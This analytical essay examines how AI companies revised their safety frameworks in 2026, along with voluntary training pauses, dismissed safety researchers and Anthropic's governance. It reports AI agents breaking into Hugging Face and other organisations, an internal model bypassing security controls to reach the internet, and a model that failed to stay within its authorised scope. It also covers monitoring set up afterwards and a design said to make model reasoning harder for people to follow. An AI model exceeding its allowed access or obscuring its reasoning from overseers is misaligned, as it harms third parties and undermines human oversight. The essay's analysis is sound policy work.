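Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He accepts that the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause alone. According to Williams and Freund, and to Zvi, he argues in part that nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding rules well, and that some of the rules turned out badly. He says that building even the existing protections took enormous effort, and that security that would keep out the most capable states is not currently possible. He also thinks that sufficient regulation is not coming, so a company that paused would do so alone.

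Anthropic's other argument is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold brings ruinous costs or a halt, the people inside the company who make that declaration have a reason not to make it, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk. The record is consistent with this worry. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only one close to the higher of the two.

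However, this argument overlooks that a company tempted to misjudge a threshold because crossing it would be burdensome could let an outside party make the judgement. Anthropic mostly removed the burden instead. Its reply that no established organisation existed to do such work was fair, but Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could have helped to create one by committing to use it.

Zvi objects more to the breach of trust than to the decision. He thinks it was honest of Anthropic to announce the change before the old rules came due, and he quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". But both say that people had relied on it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses at the mast. If outsiders supported the company or took jobs there on that understanding, Anthropic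 gained from a promise it did not keep. The only evidence for the private conversations is Habryka's recollection. Hubinger's comments were public and emphatic, although he has since said that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that they could not move.

Zvi also disputes that the old competitor clause had already made everything conditional. That clause allowed Anthropic to cross a safety line after a reckless rival had done so. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross first, when doing so may add substantial danger. His reading seems to fit the wording, and it is the best reason to treat the change as more than a clarification. He expects that Anthropic will be able to excuse almost any decision by saying that others are worse, and has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period despite real harm to itself.

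Williams and Freund began with a negative view and ended with a fairly positive one. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and actually do so, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but invoke the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, say so, and publish more. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and so were less concerned than others about losing the promise.

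Williams and Freund still see a drawback. Releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators, whereas a published report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release will not cause the same alarm. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own commitments without publishing such reports. Williams and Freund would have liked more commitments that a company could easily keep even if its competitors made none, such as having a minimum number of staff work on the Roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to sign off before releasing any model above a certain capability level.

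### The first threshold under the new policy

The new arrangements faced a serious test within nine months. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the doubling looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

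Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its pace here means making two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective scale then grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so the pace has doubled when effective scale grows 81-fold in one year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve that.

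In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition again. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI restored the old speed, AI would be responsible for half of all progress. The threshold still would not be met, because Anthropic also requires the pace to be twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a trend that is only holding steady may not be that. This reasoning is reasonable, but the company changed the threshold it was about to be measured against twice in five months, counting an earlier clarification in April. It did so openly, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists the revised threshold first in its section on policy changes.

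In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen an unredacted copy, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

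Readers could not settle the matter for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say that there had been redactions. This gave outsiders a good deal more than they had before 2026, but the public still has to trust METR's word in addition to Anthropic's.

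On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, found the statement in an amended prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors in a prospectus. In the previous version, Anthropic had admitted that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Anthropic based the November finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects of future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

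The 2025 version of the policy would have called for stronger protections in response to an acceleration of this kind, and implied a pause if they were not ready. The current version calls for the security research projects, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems then search for suspicious behaviour, tests of Claude's tendencies, better internal testing of the filters, and Risk Reports with outside review. None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training, and it had already begun some of the work.

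Anthropic then went further than its policy required. At the end of November it announced the 14-day wait and the delayed training run, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports Amodei's statement that no safety incident caused the delay. Because the written rule had become weaker, a reader who judged Anthropic by the text alone would have predicted less restraint than it showed.

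### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) contains a competitor clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had broadened its own competitor clause six months earlier. So neither company was holding itself to a standard regardless of what the other did, even before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework made this plain.

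The same revision loosened OpenAI's promise, made in the first version, to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version keeps only a clause under which OpenAI may use third-party evaluations at its discretion. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the new version, but Zhu found that the list omits this one.

Google DeepMind's framework used to describe AI that dangerously speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. Under the old wording, readers could ask whether progress had doubled compared with 2020–2024. The new wording lets Google DeepMind decide both the amount of acceleration and the period used for comparison. Anthropic kept the factor of two through its revisions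 to the equivalent threshold, so METR had a figure to check.

By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind's next revision, by contrast, strengthened ten commitments and added eleven, while weakening, removing or relocating six. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments to a fairly short document and strengthened existing ones about as often as it weakened them. These two cases count against any claim that frameworks only get weaker.

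xAI has published five versions, counting a draft, and has never issued an account of what it changed. In the revision of August 2025 it loosened 17 commitments and strengthened ten. In that of June 2026 it loosened 24 and strengthened ten. A customer or official who wanted to know this would have had to compare the documents line by line.

### Counting the changes

Zhu measured how often companies change a framework without telling readers. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each had been kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows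 from a result.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Often the answer is only partly yes. A company might announce that it has made its testing rules less prescriptive without listing the rules it dropped. Such a change counts as disclosed on the lenient reading and as a silent revision on the strict one.

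The eight pairs for which the company had published some account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The 34-point gap consists entirely of those half-announced changes. It would be misleading to quote 64% as the share that companies hid, because they had at least hinted at about half of the changes it counts. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. People who write a summary may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook the details.

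Of the commitments that appeared in an older version and then changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or relocated. Where a revision came with an account of its changes, the account did not mention 70% of these loosenings on the strict reading, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs of versions, although it was tiny in some, and Anthropic's first revision was the exception. By the usual test, a pooled gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because changes made in one revision by the same people are not independent.

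The 75% figure also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, the totals in the table below are 230 loosenings and 250 strengthenings or additions, so about half of all material changes were loosenings.

| Company | Versions published | Revisions traced | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
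| xAI | 5 | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 2 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

A count of this sort gives every change equal weight, so the loss of a promise to pause counts the same as the loss of one item from a list of tests. The totals are therefore consistent both with the view that version 3.0 traded a few important commitments for many minor ones and with the view that the new reports were worth the exchange.

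Companies also revise their policies at very different rates. Anthropic accounts for 45% of all the loosenings, mostly because it has a long document that it rewrote twice. When Zhu left out one company at a time, the share of loosenings stayed between 67% and 78%, so Anthropic alone does not produce the result. But five of the twelve companies have published only one version, so they contribute nothing to the count. A company that published a vague policy and never revised it would look better by this measure than one that keeps revising a detailed policy in public.

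Anthropic is also the only company that publishes redlines, which are copies with every change marked. It has published them for five revisions, which Zhu treats as having no silent changes. A trial on one of these revisions supports this, since the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries alone left two of the five unclear on the strict reading. The rewrite of February 2026 had no redline. It contained 86 material changes, and Anthropic's account failed to identify 27 of them even on the lenient reading. One of those 27 ended a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic did explain at length why it could no longer bind itself alone, which suggests that a company can be candid about its reasons and still leave out many of its changes.

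The study's main weakness is who did the coding. Claude, Anthropic's own model, assisted with the first pass over all 710 commitments, and Zhu reviewed about a third of them at the next stage. The later checks also used Claude models, and no other person coded the texts independently. On a sample of fifty commitments, the codes from two of those models closely matched Zhu's on what had changed and how. They matched much less on whether the company had announced a change, where agreement fell below the level researchers normally accept even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all of that disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial. This distinction affects only the strict figure, which for the sample was 52% and 55% with the models' codes and 58% with Zhu's. The lenient figure and the direction of change are more reliable. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so others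 can repeat the work.

### Wording, scores and conduct

Most earlier assessments scored frameworks at a single date, so their scores go out of date when a company publishes a new version. The most thorough, by Stelling and colleagues, scores twelve companies against 65 criteria. Zhu attributes to it the point that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without a list of changes. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, but it also campaigns for much tighter limits on AI development, so a low grade partly reflects how strict it thinks companies should be.

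The fullest older evidence on companies' conduct concerns the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly shown they were doing by the end of 2024, and found an average of 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft was 17%. Some of that gap may reflect precautions that companies did not disclose. But security is also expensive and hard for customers to see, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025 and withdrew its most demanding security promise in 2026.

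This pattern fits the explanation that Anthropic's conscience stayed the same while the rewards for speed grew to outweigh it. The company kept the protections it had already built, offered reports and goals, and withdrew the commitments that could have stopped a training run. The pattern fits less well with the idea that Anthropic never meant its promises. By Karnofsky's account, the existing protections took great effort to build, and a company that was only pretending would have dropped them when they became a burden.

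The sequence also does not look like retaliation. On Anthropic's own account, no rival had yet forced it to give up the pause commitment, so it was acting on a forecast. A change of wording perhaps best shows which safeguards a company expects to be unable or unwilling to keep later, and shows little about those it uses today. Anthropic's delay that autumn is a reason not to read even those expectations too literally. Its new commitments would face a stricter test if a rival had strong and well-documented safeguards, because Anthropic has promised to hold back its most capable models until it can match such a standard, provided that every other competitor at that level meets it too.

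## When companies stopped of their own accord

Anthropic's delay was one of several times in 2026 when a leading AI company stopped work without a regulator ordering it to. OpenAI did so repeatedly between July and September. These pauses are the strongest evidence for self-restraint because they interrupted training and releases in a market where a few weeks can matter. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

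### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, among other targets. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they did so to get information they needed for a task.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on its latest models intended for release.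 It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It had written the requirements and judged for itself that it met them. OpenAI did not say in either post who ordered the pause, or describe any outside check on it. METR investigated the breach at OpenAI's invitation, but finding out what the agents did would not by itself confirm which training runs had stopped.

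As a result of the pause, OpenAI now monitors far more of its internal work, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Permanent extra monitoring is better evidence of a change in behaviour than a two-week stop, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word for both.

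The breach also showed that even a company willing to stop cannot do so if it has not noticed the danger. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI had been training models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company found out only after the break-in.

### Astra and the September pause

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release, although Astra had played no part in the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could have been the first time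 that a frontier company committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

Here OpenAI's safety framework worked as intended. The company had set a limit in advance, found that a model might exceed it, and held the model back. It released Astra about four weeks later with stronger safeguards. In a simulation based on the breach, with safeguards turned off, OpenAI's previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results, and they did not mean that the wider problem was solved.

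Later in September, an internal OpenAI model bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the company soon afterwards shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

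In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say when it ended or whether all the work had resumed, so outsiders cannot tell how long it lasted.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also stopped some of its work after an accident. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

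Anthropic's autumn delay differed in that, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, and will postpone it again if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues. It also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff is expensive and harder to reverse than changing a date.

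Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training begins. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, although it is holding back the general release of some newer ones until it can detect misuse better. But the article also provides the most convincing public evidence for the voluntary delay. Anthropic had already told investors about it in a prospectus filed on 26 October, which the law requires to be accurate.

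Anthropic's longest act of restraint drew less attention. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months.

| What the company held back | Had something already gone wrong? | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | No | February to June | Over |
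| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Yes | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI: largest planned run | Yes | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: Astra | Not with Astra | About four weeks | Released |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training | Yes | Several weeks | Unclear how much has resumed |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes | Not disclosed | Described as past, with no end date |
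| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Only in internal tests | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Not with that model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

Companies held back finished models before anyone was hurt, but except for Anthropic's autumn delay, they stopped training and testing only after something had gone wrong. This is probably because they already tested models before release and had fewer checks on internal work. OpenAI has acknowledged that before the breach it did not monitor all the internal runs in which models used tools.

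### What rivals did

Competitors did not stop when OpenAI did. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That article is a repost, and the site is a weak source for anything more than the dates. OpenAI says it decided to stop without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company has no duty to delay if it is in doubt about its rivals, so OpenAI's decision went further than Anthropic's written rules would have required in a similar position.

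OpenAI would still have preferred its competitors to pause too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a coordinated pause with staff by 11 September. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a pause would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

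By 30 November both companies' leaders wanted rules that would also bind their rivals. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but said companies had to slow down enough to steer safely. He asked Congress to legislate. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce this.

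OpenAI favours measuring progress towards the thresholds with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. A shared limit based on such scores would have the same weakness as the pauses.

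### Good character, fear or self-interest

If good character explains the pauses, we would expect companies to sometimes stop before any harm occurs, even when stopping hurts their business and nobody is forcing them. The hold on Mythos and Anthropic's autumn delay both fit this well. Amodei says his company has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points". Zvi partly agrees, but adds that at other times Anthropic does not do the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

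Fear of courts and regulators better explains the timing of OpenAI's first pause. The breach had a victim that could sue, and once a company knows that its agents can break out, a second break-out is much harder to defend as an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented. Carrying on unchanged was therefore legally riskier after July, whatever the managers' character. A federal inquiry into AI companies had also begun. Fear of new legislation explains Anthropic's delay less well. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety laws more likely, but Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus before the vote.

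Commercial self-interest seems the simplest explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers give such models access to their own systems, and a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product even if it never causes a catastrophe. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so it could have used any capacity that a slowdown freed. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down suits AI companies in general, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit.

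Anthropic's shares closed 16% higher on 30 November, according to UA.News. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a cost, because the shares joined a major index that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and investors had known about the delay for a month.

Self-interest in the product does less to explain the pauses in internal training. Customers never interact with those runs, so a company that cared only about its products could have fixed the finished model and left the rest alone. Conscience and fear of another breach would each have led to the pauses, and I doubt that anyone outside OpenAI can tell the two motives apart on the present evidence.

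As far as the companies have disclosed, none of these pauses involved withdrawing a product that was already earning money, and the longest lasted about four months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's steps but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. In the game between two firms, the pauses show that managers' conscience and fear of an accident carry some weight, but not that they would be enough to sustain a pause for years.

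### Staff who object

Staff can notice dangers that outsiders cannot see, and companies need their skills. The employees' July letter put a slowdown on the public agenda but did not oblige any employer to act. In September, after resignations and public warnings by former researchers, Altman talked to his staff about a joint pause. The timing suggests that the pressure influenced him, although OpenAI paused only after another security failure.

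Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned that month and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. An employee who resigns in public gives up a well-paid job, which makes the warning more credible. The company also loses an internal critic, who will no longer see what happens there. If its most worried employees leave, a company may become less cautious.

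OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October, which shows the danger for those who stay. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

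The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was dismissed for how he did it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

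The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the inquiry began after a September news article about a design in Astra that was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through self-deleting messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats. The researchers deny breaking any rules.

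Both sides may be partly right. A design that hides a model's reasoning is a trade secret, but safety evaluators would also want to know about it. An employee who discusses it outside the company could be both leaking confidential information and raising a safety concern. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. But OpenAI investigated and decided a case in which the researchers' disclosures might have embarrassed it.

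The three warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they sent their letter to board members and three internal oversight groups, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with the monitors. Until staff know what they may tell the monitors, saying little is the safest way to protect their jobs.

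### What whistleblower protection changes

Whistleblower protection takes part of that decision away from the employer. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a frontier AI developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger or violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company may not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report, and large developers must also give these staff a way to report anonymously within the company.

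The burden of proof matters most. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, for legitimate reasons. A judge would then examine the company's reasons, which it could otherwise keep private.

Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in unvested shares if dismissed, and puts the chance of dismissal after reporting a danger at 30%. The expected cost of reporting is then $600,000. If legal protection reduces the chance to 5%, the expected cost falls to $100,000. More people will report when they stand to lose less, and managers who know this have more reason to fix a problem before someone reports it.

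The law would probably have given the three OpenAI researchers only limited help. Conversations with METR or independent researchers would not count as protected reports, because the law does not list them as recipients. Concerns the three raised with their managers might count, if the danger was serious enough. An employee who wants protection therefore has to go to a manager or a government office, even when the people best able to understand the problem work at an outside evaluator.

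## Ownership and boards designed to resist profit pressure

An employee who reports a danger still needs someone with authority to act on it. In an ordinary company the directors have that authority, but shareholders can replace them if they give up too much profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to shield their boards from this pressure. Anthropic uses a trust and special classes of shares, while OpenAI has kept a charity in control. Both are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that frees directors from having to put profit first.

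### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

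The directors decide how much weight each interest gets. A Delaware court will normally accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board could therefore satisfy the duty by delaying a dangerous model for six months, or by weighing the danger and releasing the model anyway.

In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed such doubts and refused, but they could also have accepted.

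Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets*, a vendor's blog post, puts the minimum holding at 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. For a listed company, the smaller amount is enough. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which thousands of funds could probably afford. People a model might harm cannot sue under this duty unless they own that much stock. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not the victims. Most shareholders also have more reason to complain about lost profit than about too little caution.

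Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation's legal form permits directors to balance public interests with shareholder value, but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. There is also little experience with public benefit corporations of Anthropic's size. The next most valuable listed one, the software maker Veeva Systems, is worth about a thirtieth as much, according to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*.

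### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of shares

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to add the missing accountability. Its lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust exists to pursue a purpose rather than to enrich beneficiaries. It at first chose one of Anthropic's five directors and was later to choose a majority. It also receives advance notice of certain major decisions. The five trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, own no Anthropic stock.

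The October 2026 prospectus divides Anthropic's ownership into five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the seven founders control | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
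| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic has only one Class F share. Each founder who stays with the company has one vote on how to use it, and a majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders in any general shareholder vote, and issuing more shares will not dilute their votes. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the founders together own about 10% of Anthropic in roughly equal parts, so any four of them hold less than 6% of its stock.

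Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills three on its own, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person. Head Topics is a weak source, but Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, told DT Next much the same. He thinks the changes before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed.

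The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts those that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Amodei is also a founder of the company, and the committee limits the trust's power over the board.

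### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter summarised in *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026). Fried considers this power useful, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will compromise before a dispute gets out of hand. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post from before the listing, was harsher, concluding from what was then public that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

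Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Anthropic says on the cover that the founders' 50.1% of the vote does not extend to electing Class T directors, so they cannot replace the trust's choices in an ordinary vote. They would need some special procedure, and the "limited matters" on which employees vote could include one. But the cover does not list those matters or specify who may amend the trust.

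Zvi also reports that employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right on both points, the employees who pledged the most could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. They may care more than most about Anthropic's mission, but the causes they support will receive more money if the share price rises.

### Delaying a profitable model

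Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn $1 billion a month, and its safety staff want three more months of testing. The delay would cost up to $3 billion.

If the chief executive agrees with them, he can order the three-month delay for safety testing himself. The board could reverse his decision with four of its seven votes. The trust's three directors could not prevent that alone, but the founders choose three of the other four directors, so a reversal is unlikely unless the founders are divided. Public shareholders could propose an earlier release, but they would lose the vote. They could also sue, but a court would probably accept the delay as a reasonable balance. Their only other option would be to sell their shares.

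If the chief executive wants to release the model at once, the safety staff have a much harder job. They could take their case to the trustees, but the trust cannot order a delay. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, because it acts only through its seats on the board (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The trust's three directors would need a fourth vote, most likely from the director whom the trust nominated but cannot replace without the committee's consent. If that director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead by four votes to three.

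If the fourth director supports the delay, the board can order it and could dismiss a chief executive who refused. If Zvi's reading is correct, the founders might then try to overrule the trust. Fried also says that some board decisions need more than a simple majority. If a delay were one of them, the trust would find it harder to get one approved.

Anthropic's structure is therefore good at protecting founders who want to be careful. It does less to stop founders who do not.

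### The November 2026 share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company sold 956 million shares, and its founders sold more than 23 million of their own. Together with a planned $26 billion in private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, these sales came to more than $107 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

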